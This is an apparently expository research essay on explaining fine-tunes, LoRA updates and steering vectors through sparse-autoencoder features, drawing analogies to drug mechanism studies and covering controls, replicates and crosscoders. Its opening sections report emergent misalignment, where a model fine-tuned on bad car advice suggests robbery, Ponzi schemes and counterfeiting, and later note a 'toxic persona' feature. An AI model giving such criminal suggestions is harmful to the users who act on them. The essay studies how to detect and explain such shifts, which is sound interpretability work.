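# Attributing the effects of model edits and fine-tunes to interpretable mechanisms

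## What it means to explain a change to a model

After a language model's main training, developers can change its behavior by training it further, editing its weights directly, or adding to its internal state while it runs. Explaining such a change means finding the parts of the model that produce it. Biologists have much the same task when they study how an effective drug works, and some of their methods transfer to models.

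The training data alone can be a poor guide to why a model's behaviour changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small dataset of wrong answers to questions about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ideas for making money, the original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. The fine-tuned model, in the example on OpenAI's page about the work, started its list with robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Fine-tuning on correct car advice had no such effect. A person who read all 6,000 training examples would learn very little about why the model now suggests crimes when asked how to make money.

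Wang and colleagues describe the difficulty as a mismatch of concepts. The words that describe the training task ("producing insecure code", in another of their cases) differ from those that describe the result ("being generally evil"), and something inside the model connects the two. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect and named it emergent misalignment. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026), a summary of their *Nature* paper, still lists its cause as a matter for further work.

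### Activations and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out a rescaling step, as

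$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$, $h'_\ell$ the vector after attention and $h_\ell$ the vector that leaves. The running total is the residual stream, and the numbers in it at a given layer and token are the model's activations. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token. Since everything goes into one sum, a change made at layer 10 reaches every later layer.

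The individual numbers in an activation are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the $d$-dimensional space and letting the directions overlap a little. A feature is a direction in this space that tends to correspond to a concept a person can name. If concepts are directions, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of features. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that fails for some concepts. They also require that raising or lowering a feature change the behaviour that goes with its concept, so a direction that only correlates with the concept does not qualify.

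A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate features by learning to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the encoder and the decoder are

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder takes an activation $h$, multiplies it by a matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ with $F$ rows (usually many more than $d$), adds an offset $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero and lets none be negative. This gives $z$, a list of $F$ feature strengths. The decoder multiplies each strength $z_i$ by the $i$-th column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, which is the direction of feature $i$, then adds everything up with a second offset $b_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The sum $\hat h$ should come out close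 to $h$. Training minimises

$$\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}(z),$$

in which the first term penalises a bad reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Some designs drop the second term and simply keep the $k$ largest strengths for each token.

Training produces unlabeled directions. To label feature $i$, a researcher (or, often, another language model) reads the texts on which $z_i$ is highest and looks for what they share. The dictionaries can be very large, and the SAE of Wang and colleagues has 2.1 million features. Even so, $\hat h$ never equals $h$ exactly, and if a fine-tune changes only the difference $h - \hat h$, a list of features will not show the change.

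### Ways to change a model

Much of a transformer's arithmetic consists of multiplying an activation by a weight matrix $W$ and adding a bias vector $b$. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this to write the common kinds of change in one formula:

$$h_{i+1} = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h_i + (b + m_2\,\Delta b).$$

$\Delta W$ and $\Delta b$ are the changes to the weights and the bias, and the multipliers $m_1$ and $m_2$ set their strength.

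A steering vector leaves the weights unchanged, so $\Delta W$ is zero. The developer adds the same vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activations at some layer while the model runs. One simple way to compute the vector is to average the activations on texts that show a trait and subtract the average on texts that do not.

In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced an efficient form of fine-tuning that freezes $W$ and trains a change $\Delta W = BA$. If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. They found that a rank of one or two can be enough for GPT-3, whose activations have 12,288 dimensions. Full fine-tuning has no rank limit and may change every weight, all 175 billion in GPT-3's case. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers,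 LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536, and a steering vector has 4,096.

The formula shows less plainly how each change depends on the text. A steering vector adds the same vector whatever the input. A rank-1 LoRA update has the form $\Delta W = pq^\top$, so it adds $(q\cdot h)\,p$. The direction is always $p$, but the amount depends on how far the incoming activation $h$ points along $q$. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) accordingly treats steering as a restricted case of a rank-1 LoRA update. A higher-rank update can have one effect on questions about cars and a different effect on questions about money, and a description that averages over many texts will combine the two.

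Fine-tunes also differ in their training signal. Training on examples raises the probability of each token in a set of target answers. With preferences, people or a grading model compare or score answers, and training makes the favoured ones more likely. Much safety training works this way. Wang and colleagues produced broad misalignment both with examples and with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer. An edit of a single fact is much narrower. It changes the weights of one or a few MLP layers so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, for example, and ideally leaves everything else unchanged.

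For all of these, the formula gives the exact shift at the layer where the change enters. Later layers then process that shift together with the rest of the text, and the effect on their outputs has to be measured.

### Three levels of answer

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually holds the instructions for a protein. To make the protein, the cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA, and the amount of this RNA is the gene's expression. Laboratories can measure the expression of thousands of genes at once. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the cell, such as a drug or the removal of a gene. *Application of perturbation gene expression profiles in drug discovery* (Szalai and Veres, 2023) defines a perturbation's signature as the difference in expression between perturbed and control conditions. For a model, the counterpart of this signature is a list of how much each feature's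 strength changed.

A drug's mechanism of action is the biological interaction through which it produces its effect. Drugs can reach patients before this mechanism is understood. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* (Trapotsi, Hosseini-Gerami and Bender, 2021) cites metformin, a standard diabetes drug whose workings are still unclear. It also describes Dimebon, an old antihistamine that went into trials for Alzheimer's disease because researchers thought it stabilised mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. Small trials showed gains in cognition, consistent with this explanation, but a large trial showed none. Later studies found that the explanation was wrong and that the drug mainly blocks a histamine receptor and a serotonin receptor, which accounts for the early gains without any effect on the disease.

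Explaining a change is hard partly because "how does it work?" has answers at several levels. *Meta-path Based Prioritization of Functional Drug Actions with Multi-Level Biological Networks* (Yoon and Lee, 2019) separates molecular, functional and phenotypic drug actions. For example, captopril acts directly on a protein called ACE, blood vessels widen in response, and the patient's blood pressure falls. All three statements are true, but the functional one probably helps most in understanding the drug's effect.

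Statins show how misleading it can be to read a change at one level as if it were a change at another. A statin blocks HMGCR, an enzyme that cells need to make cholesterol. The cell responds to the shortage by expressing more of the genes for making cholesterol and for taking it in from outside. In *Urine-sample-derived human induced pluripotent stem cells*, a day of pravastatin raised expression of the HMGCR gene itself by 93% on average in the control cells (with wide scatter), and the cells' uptake of LDL cholesterol rose by 25%. *Hepatic transcriptomic signatures of statin treatment are associated with impaired glucose homeostasis* shows the same pattern in people. It drew on 910 human liver samples and reports 98 genes whose expression changed under statins. Expression rose for 85 of them, and the largest rise was in a gene for another enzyme in cholesterol synthesis. Someone who took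 this signature at face value would identify the right pathway but conclude that statins promote cholesterol production.

Statins change the expression of their target, which is unusual for a drug. *Drug target prioritization by perturbed gene expression and network information* checked 42,331 known targets of drugs in the Connectivity Map, a public library of signatures, and found that 97% showed no change in expression under the drug, counting only changes of at least 1.5-fold with a p-value of at most 0.05.

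In a language model, the levels are the weights or activations that the developer altered, the features that respond, and the text that comes out. A drug's direct target may be unknown, but anyone with both sets of weights can subtract one from the other to get $\Delta W$ exactly. However, $\Delta W$ is a very large table of unlabeled numbers. In the car-advice case, the first level is fully available but useless by itself, the third is the bank robbery, and the open question is which features respond at the second.

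At the middle level, changed features may be a consequence of the model's new behavior rather than its cause. Szalai and Veres warn of the same problem in biology, where genes with changed expression are often a consequence of the condition under study. Once a model has written the words "rob a bank", for example, features for crime will be active on the tokens that follow, whatever made it write them. The search for a mechanism therefore starts with a long list of changed features, but completing it requires intervening on them.

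### What corresponds to what

| Biology | Language model | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Feature | The unit whose level is compared |
| Expression | Feature strength $z_i$ | The level itself |
| Pathway | Feature set | A group of units with a shared label |
| Cell line | Probe prompts | The setting of the measurement |
| Dose | Steering strength | How hard the perturbation pushes |
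| Replicate | Training seed | A repeat that exposes chance variation |
| Control treatment | Control fine-tune | The baseline for everything unspecific |

A signature depends on both the drug and the cell line, and a comparison of two models can likewise depend on the probe prompts, the fixed texts on which researchers compare them. In *Long-Term Treatment with Simvastatin Leads to Reduced Migration Capacity*, simvastatin raised HMGCR expression in three lines of prostate cancer cells and left it unchanged in a fourth, PC-3, while two other statins raised it in all four. Wang and colleagues compared their models on 44 prompts chosen because they might elicit misaligned answers. Prompts on an unrelated topic could well have put other features at the top.

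The idea of dose also applies to model changes. At higher concentrations, a drug affects more unintended targets, and general toxicity can mask the specific response. Xu and colleagues tested steering, LoRA and direct weight changes on two language models at many strengths. The push towards the target concept grew roughly in proportion to strength at first, then levelled off. The models' ability to write coherent, relevant answers was best near zero strength and declined as strength increased in either direction. A signature measured at high strength may therefore mostly reflect this general decline rather than the specific effect of the change.

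A control fine-tune, like a dummy treatment in a cell experiment, shows which changes occur without the ingredient being studied. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares a model trained on harmful data with one trained on benign data from the same field, so that features that change only because of the subject matter cancel out. With LoRA, the training seed sets the random initial values of $A$ as well as the order of the examples, so runs with different seeds start from different parameters even when their data is identical.

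The comparison between genes and features in the table's first row is the weakest. Two laboratories that report on HMGCR mean the same gene, because genes exist before anyone measures them, but features are produced by a training run and can differ between runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a match in the other dictionary. By this measure, 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Many of the unmatched features had sensible labels, so a sensible label is no sign that a feature will appear in another training run.

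Gerasimov and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2: a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The two results are hard to compare directly, because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only decoder directions and used a much smaller dictionary than the Llama one, and Paulo and Belrose saw overlap shrink as dictionaries grew. The more useful finding is that most features recur either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones are rarer, tend to track surface details such as word fragments, and have little effect on the model's predictions. As a group, however, they span much the same region of activation space from run to run, which gives some reason to trust statements about groups of features more than statements about single ones.

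Even a stable feature can behave in ways no gene does. Barez and colleagues describe absorption, in which a general feature such as "starts with S" fails to activate on the word "short" because a feature for that particular word activates instead. Larger dictionaries also split one feature into several, so the count of changed features depends partly on dictionary size. Two signatures are comparable only if they use the same dictionary, and crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once, are an attempt to provide a shared one. Pathways are also less well defined than genes. Yoon and Lee noted in 2019 that two-thirds of the terms in the standard catalogue of gene functions had no genes attached. Biologists do at least share that catalogue, whereas feature sets have to be rebuilt for each dictionary.

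In other respects, a change to a model is easier to study than a drug's effect on a cell. Gene expression is inherently noisy, and a measurement captures only one moment of a changing process. Standard sequencing also destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a drug. Researchers can copy a model exactly and run the original and changed versions on the same tokens, so that every difference in activations comes from the change, apart from tiny rounding effects. They can also remove a LoRA update by subtracting $BA$, or switch off one feature halfway through the computation and let the rest run. Within a single forward pass, nothing flows backwards, so a model has no equivalent of the feedback that makes a statin raise expression of the gene for its own target. Feedback occurs only when the model's output is fed back in as input, and researchers can prevent that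 by giving both versions the same finished text.

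## Measuring which features an edit changed

The simplest way to get a signature is to use a single SAE, trained on the original model and not trained further. A researcher runs the original and changed models on the same probe prompts, records the activations at one layer, passes both sets through the SAE's encoder, and subtracts one set of outputs from the other. Barez and colleagues call this a simple baseline, but it was enough for Wang and colleagues to find features behind the bad-advice result.

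Write $z_i(M,x,t)$ for the strength of feature $i$ when model $M$ reads token $t$ of text $x$. Averaging over the $T_x$ tokens of each text, then over the $P$ texts, gives one number per feature and model:

$$\bar z_i(M)=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t} z_i(M,x,t), \qquad \Delta_i(M)=\bar z_i(M)-\bar z_i(M_0),$$

where $M_0$ is the original model. The list of all the $\Delta_i$ is the raw signature. Wang and colleagues worked from a raw list. They averaged it over nine misaligned models, took 1,000 candidate features from it, and let a causal test sort out which ones mattered.

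Without such a test the raw list is hard to read, because some features move a lot between any two fine-tunes. The remedy is to train several models on the data of interest and several on control data, and to divide by the ordinary variation:

$$S_i=\frac{\overline{\Delta}_i^{\,\text{test}}-\overline{\Delta}_i^{\,\text{control}}}{s_i+s_0}.$$

The bars are averages over training runs, and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of $\Delta_i$ between runs of the same kind. The small constant $s_0$ stops a feature that hardly ever varies from getting an enormous score. Here is an invented example with three test runs on wrong car advice, three control runs on correct car advice, and $s_0=0$:

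| Feature | Change, test runs | Change, control runs | Difference of means | $s_i$ | $S_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car repair | 0.46, 0.50, 0.54 | 0.44, 0.48, 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| List formatting | 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 | −0.10, 0.10, 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.9 |
| Sarcastic advice | 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 | −0.01, 0.00, 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 12 |

The car repair feature ranks first by raw change, and the sarcasm feature ranks last. The controls cancel out the change in the car repair feature because it rises in any model trained on questions about cars. The scaling lowers the rank of the list formatting feature because its average change comes mostly from one run.

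Real signatures are much longer and have a long tail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a maths dataset of 817 examples and found that the 100 most changed features accounted for 25% of the total change. That is a lot for 100 features, but reading only those features misses three quarters of the change. When the original model was given worked solutions in its prompt, without fine-tuning, 57 of the 100 most changed features were the same.

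### What the two models read

Prompts that draw out the new behaviour usually give the clearest signature, but choosing them requires already knowing the behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. The study trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. For each of twelve models based on Gemma 3 1B, a language model judged which of the 150 features that had risen most had labels related to the quirk. On 50 general-knowledge prompts, only one of the twelve models scored above the noise level (6.2% relevant features against 5.7%). On 20 prompts about the quirk's own subject, all five submarine models scored above it, but the models trained to favour Italian food still mostly fell below it. Each noise level is a rough estimate from just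 seven control scores, so the 6.2% result is weak evidence.

Wang and colleagues got better results without eliciting prompts. When they ranked features by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, the "toxic persona" feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. This is probably partly because emergent misalignment is broad, while Szablewski and colleagues designed their quirks not to appear off-topic. A change that depends on a trigger may not show up on neutral text. It makes sense to run both kinds of prompt and keep the two signatures separate, since pooling them dilutes any change that appears in only one.

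Prompts chosen to elicit a behavior also activate features for their own wording. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) used questions with words like "left" and "behind" to look for spatial-reasoning features in a model that answers questions about images. A feature for the word "left" would also activate on these questions, so they kept only features that stayed active under neutral instructions. Comparing two models on identical prompts removes most of this problem, except where the fine-tune has changed how strongly the model reacts to the words.

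Then there is the matter of who writes the text. If each model writes its own answers and the researcher measures features on those, the result mixes two things. Let $x_0$ be text by the original model $M_0$ and $x_1$ text by the changed model $M_1$. Leaving out the feature index,

$$\bar z(M_1,x_1)-\bar z(M_0,x_0)=\big[\bar z(M_1,x_1)-\bar z(M_0,x_1)\big]+\big[\bar z(M_0,x_1)-\bar z(M_0,x_0)\big].$$

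The first bracket measures the effect of the changed computation by comparing both models on the same text. The second measures the effect of the changed text on the unmodified model. In the car-advice case, the crime features that activate after the words "rob a bank" would mostly fall in the second bracket.

Some methods deliberately measure changes in the text. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) includes one that feeds two models' responses to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and finds which of Llama's SAE features fire more often on one set of responses than on the other. This method describes differences in the outputs well, but it uses no activations from the two models being compared, so it provides no information about their mechanisms.

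For studying mechanisms, the cleanest choice is to stop measuring at the end of the prompt, before either model has written anything. This may miss features that activate only during the answer. If resources allow, a researcher can run both models on both texts, which gives both brackets.

### Tokens and layers

Wang and colleagues averaged each feature's value over every token of a conversation except those in the system message (the developer's standing instructions). Averaging gives more weight to features that stay active through long passages, so it is well suited to detecting a persona. But a feature that rises by 10 on one token of a 200-token prompt is easy to miss, because its mean rises by only 0.05. Szablewski and colleagues instead took each feature's highest value in each prompt. This picks up such brief rises, but a single unusual token can determine the result.

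Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that fewer than 1% of tokens, mainly the marker that opens a text and some line breaks, have activations with extremely large norms. An SAE trained on one version of a model reconstructs these activations very badly in the other version. It is sensible to exclude these tokens but unwise to exclude the whole beginning of a text, because the first few tokens of even random text often carry a trace of the fine-tuning (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

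A signature taken where a steering vector enters describes the vector more than the model's response to it, which only develops in later layers. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compared LoRA updates from different seeds. Their weight changes looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.026, but this is partly explained by the matrix $A$, which starts out random and barely moves in training. Agreement between the resulting changes in activations rose from 0.355 one layer in to 0.595 by the sixteenth layer and 0.860 where features were read out for the task. A signature taken very early would therefore have made near-identical fine-tunes look quite different. Those runs all learned one narrow task, and runs with a looser objective might agree less.

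A later layer isn't always the better choice either. Szablewski and colleagues also steered each model with its own activation differences to see whether the quirk would appear in its output. This worked considerably better at the middle layer for the Italian-food models and at the later layers for the submarine models. Each dictionary belongs to one layer, so signatures from two layers have no features in common and have to be read separately. Choosing a layer afterwards because its feature list looks the most sensible makes it easier to mistake a chance pattern for an effect of the edit. It is safer to choose the layer in advance or report all of them.

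### Doses and controls

Measuring a change at several strengths, or doses, helps separate its specific effect from the general decline at high strength. With LoRA, a researcher can vary the dose by adding only a fraction of $BA$ to the original weights. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the training step as the dose and tracks the drift of many saved checkpoints in a 256-feature SAE trained only on the original model's activations. A feature whose activation rises steadily from the lowest dose is a better candidate for a specific effect than one that appears only at the highest dose.

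Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in the training data. At 5%, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared when the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The internal measurement was therefore more sensitive than the behavioural one here, although Wang and colleagues had picked the feature for its link with misalignment.

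A control fine-tune should match the real one in number of examples, subject, format, and training settings. For a steering vector, the usual control is a random vector of equal length, since adding any vector of that length disturbs the model somewhat. A vector for an unrelated concept is a stricter control, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions aligns with almost no features.

One random draw may also be unrepresentative. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests the effect of removing certain attention heads (the separate units inside an attention layer) from a model, with the removal of random heads as the control. The original experiments used one random draw throughout. For OLMo 1B, the results of eight more draws differed by about one percentage point, with the original in the middle, so the single draw had been adequate. For Pythia 1B, the effect of removing random heads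 depended mostly on which heads were drawn.

Szablewski and colleagues used their other models as controls. They scored the submarine models for Italian food and the Italian food models for submarines, and took the results as the noise level. They also tried skipping the subtraction and looking only at the strongest features of each fine-tuned model. On prompts about the quirk's subject, the original Gemma model then also scored above the noise level for both quirks, since features for submarines, for example, are active in any model processing text about navies.

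### Three runs are three observations

Suppose a researcher trains three models on the same data with different seeds and measures each on 10,000 tokens. If the claim is about what this training data does to a model, the researcher has three observations, not 30,000.

The reason is that two sources of variation are at work. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the spread of a feature's true average change between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{token}}$ its spread between tokens within a run. With $R$ runs of $N$ tokens each, and treating tokens generously as independent,

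$$\mathrm{Var}(\overline{\Delta}_i)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{token}}^2}{RN}.$$

Adding tokens shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma_{\text{run}}=0.1$ and $\sigma_{\text{token}}=1$, the true standard error is about 0.058, but pooling the 30,000 tokens gives 0.0058. An ordinary fluctuation between seeds will then look like an effect of ten standard errors.

Biologists made this mistake with single-cell sequencing, which measures gene expression in thousands of cells from a handful of animals or people. Many standard methods treated every cell as a separate observation. In *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression*, Squair, Gautier and colleagues (2021) randomly split untreated samples into two groups and looked for differences. Methods that compared individual cells reported hundreds of genes whose expression differed between the groups.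 These false discoveries were the genes that naturally vary most from one sample to the next. In simulations, adding more cells increased the number of false discoveries, while adding more replicates reduced it.

They also checked findings from real data in the lab. In mice with spinal cord injuries, they compared the most popular cell-by-cell test with a method that accounts for replicates, and remeasured 19 genes that only one of the two had identified. The new measurements confirmed five of the six genes from the replicate-aware method and three of the thirteen from the cell-by-cell test.

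A simple repair, called pseudobulk, is to add up all the cells from each animal before comparing animals. The six best of the fourteen methods in the comparison all did this. When Squair and colleagues shuffled cells between animals before adding them up, the advantage disappeared, so the benefit comes from keeping the replicates intact rather than from averaging as such. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions*, an independent comparison of 18 methods, also favours pseudobulk.

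Like pseudobulk analysis, the formula for $S_i$ reduces each run to one number per feature before comparing anything. It needs enough runs, and projects often have too few. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had been ranking training recipes by benchmark score without ever running the same recipe twice. The benchmark's 1,000 questions implied a sampling error of ±3.4 percentage points, but when one recipe was rerun with new seeds, the variation from training was roughly twice as large.

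Results don't always vary that much between training runs. Szablewski and colleagues retrained one family of models with two further orderings of the data, and their interpretability scores barely changed in almost every case. They note that this family was hard to interpret to begin with, and low scores have little room to vary. Wang and colleagues plotted three seeds per dataset for misalignment itself, but only one per dataset when they linked a "sarcasm in fiction" feature to absurd answers. The same pattern recurs across several of their datasets from different fields, which partly makes up for using one seed.

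The appropriate replicate depends on the claim. A claim about how one released model differs from its original requires no retraining, and its uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. For a steering vector, the natural replicate is a new vector computed from a fresh sample of example texts.

### Whether the old dictionary fits the new model

All of this assumes that an SAE trained on the original model can still describe the changed one. In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested this by replacing a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction and measuring how well the model still predicted text. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, the prediction loss (lower is better) was 1.70 with no replacement, 1.78 with an SAE trained on the chat model and 1.80 with one trained on the original model. By this measure, the original model's SAE seemed to transfer almost perfectly. It did somewhat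 less well on a stricter measure, explaining 61% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69% for the chat model's own SAE. On Gemma v1 2B, transfer failed, and the loss rose from 3.13 to over 10. The two Gemma versions had unusually different weights. These figures exclude the tokens with enormous activations.

More recent tests also show that whether a fixed SAE dictionary still fits depends on how far fine-tuning has moved the model. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that matches images with captions. The SAE left 22% of the variance unexplained in the original model. After ordinary fine-tuning on image classification, it left 128% unexplained, which is worse than no reconstruction, and only 19% of the original features survived. When training penalised large movements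 of the activations, the unexplained share stayed at 23%, although the overlap in features was just 67%. A fixed dictionary is useful in cases like this, where it still fits but the features in use have changed.

How well an SAE fits can also differ between tokens in one model. Naghashyar and colleagues continued training a language model's SAEs on a version of the model that also takes images. The SAEs left 0.5% of the variance unexplained when trained on text tokens and 3.7% when trained on image tokens, even though the text training used far fewer tokens. The check therefore has to use the same kind of text as the signature.

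A good fit to both models still doesn't settle the matter, because the change is usually small next to the activations themselves and could sit entirely in $e=h-\hat h$, the part that the SAE misses. The change in activation on any token splits exactly into

$$\Delta h = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Delta z+\Delta e .$$

Morelli and colleagues use the squared size of $\Delta e$ as a training penalty to keep a fine-tune within what the features can express. It works equally well as a diagnostic when divided by the squared size of $\Delta h$. The ratio $\|\Delta e\|^2/\|\Delta h\|^2$, averaged over tokens, is close to 0 if the features account for the change, and close to 1 if the list of changed features describes very little of it, however sensible the labels look. Published signatures should include this ratio, since calculating it takes almost no compute.

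If the SAE fits the changed model poorly, a researcher can continue training it on that model. Kissane and colleagues needed only 5 million tokens for this, compared with 800 million for a new SAE of similar quality. But the features' directions may change during this training, so feature 512 may not mean the same thing afterwards. Naghashyar and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each feature's old and new directions, and treated a low value as one sign that fine-tuning had given the feature a new role. Wang and colleagues expect an ordinary SAE to be adequate for brief fine-tunes and suggest crosscoders for longer ones.

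### Dictionaries that disagree

Many different dictionaries can fit the same activations well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with varying amounts of data and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of the features matched strictly, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens. Low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that another run would find the same features.

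Comparing more seeds reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the other eight. They found more overlap with longer training and less in SAEs that keep only the $k$ strongest features. The SAE of Wang and colleagues is of this type and very large, both of which would tend to reduce overlap, but its training on 136 billion tokens would tend to increase it. Nobody has reported how much of its list would reappear under another seed.

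Much of the disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds is about how to divide up the same content. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) takes maps of which features influence which and translates them from one seed's dictionary into another's. The translated map reproduced 25% of the original (in squared size) when each feature was allowed one counterpart, and 57% when each was allowed up to 32. One large change in a signature under the first dictionary can therefore appear in the second as dozens of small ones, each too weak to stand out from the noise.

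One safeguard is to compute the signature with two independently trained dictionaries and accept a claim such as "features to do with sarcasm rose" only if both feature lists support it. The results can also be compared without matching features. Each dictionary's reconstruction of the change, $W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\Delta z$, is a vector in the model's activation space, so we can measure the cosine similarity between the two vectors. If they point the same way but the feature lists differ, the dictionaries are describing the same change with different features.

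## Feature dictionaries trained on both models

If fine-tuning creates a new direction, a dictionary trained only on the original model has no column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ that points along it. The change then appears in the reconstruction error, or is spread thinly over old features that overlap with it. A second dictionary trained on the changed model would capture the new direction, but its features would have no fixed counterparts in the first dictionary.

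*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposed the crosscoder to describe both models with a single dictionary.

### One list of strengths, two decoders

Both models read the same text. Write $h^0$ for the original model's activation at some layer and token, and $h^1$ for the changed model's. The crosscoder computes a single strength for each feature from both:

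$$z_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(u_i^0\cdot h^0+u_i^1\cdot h^1+b_i\big),$$

where $u_i^0$ and $u_i^1$ are encoder directions, $b_i$ is an offset, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder for each model:

$$\hat h^m=\sum_i z_i\,d_i^m+c^m,\qquad m=0,1.$$

A feature therefore has the same strength $z_i$ in both models, but its direction $d_i^m$ can differ in angle and in length. For each token, training minimises

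$$\sum_{m}\|h^m-\hat h^m\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\big(\|d_i^0\|+\|d_i^1\|\big).$$

If only the changed model uses a concept, the vector $d_i^0$ adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction of $h^0$, and training shrinks it to zero. This makes the relative length of the two decoder vectors a measure of exclusivity:

$$\rho_i=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_i^1\|-\|d_i^0\|}{\max(\|d_i^0\|,\|d_i^1\|)}\right).$$

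A value near 0.5 means both models have the feature, 1 means only the changed model has it, and 0 means only the original has it.

The penalty adds the two lengths separately so that it can push either one all the way to zero. Shortening either vector by a given amount always reduces the sum by that amount, however short the vector already is. An ordinary SAE trained on the two concatenated activations would instead penalise $\sqrt{\|d_i^0\|^2+\|d_i^1\|^2}$. Once $d_i^0$ is short, shortening it further hardly changes that square root, so the penalty wouldn't push it all the way to zero.

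Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The features fell into three clear groups, those shared by both models and those exclusive to each, with four to five thousand in each exclusive group. Most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. The two models' decoder directions for a shared feature nearly always aligned, but for a few thousand features they were almost unrelated or even opposed, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way.

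### Shared features that look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $A$ to a model's activation and the crosscoder's version of that vector has length $p$. If we ignore all other features, the loss for that model is $(A-p)^2+\lambda p$, which is lowest at $p=A-\lambda/2$, or at $p=0$ if $A$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=0.8$, a concept of length 1 in the changed model and 0.3 in the original gets decoder contributions of 0.6 and 0. The ratio $\rho_i$ is then exactly 1, although the original model uses the concept at 30% of its strength in the changed model.

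The second is latent decoupling. A crosscoder can replace one shared feature by a pair, one with decoder vectors $(d^0, 0)$ and the other with $(0, d^1)$, both active at strength $z$. The reconstructions are identical, and so is the penalty:

$$z\big(\|d^0\|+\|d^1\|\big)=z\big(\|d^0\|+0\big)+z\big(0+\|d^1\|\big).$$

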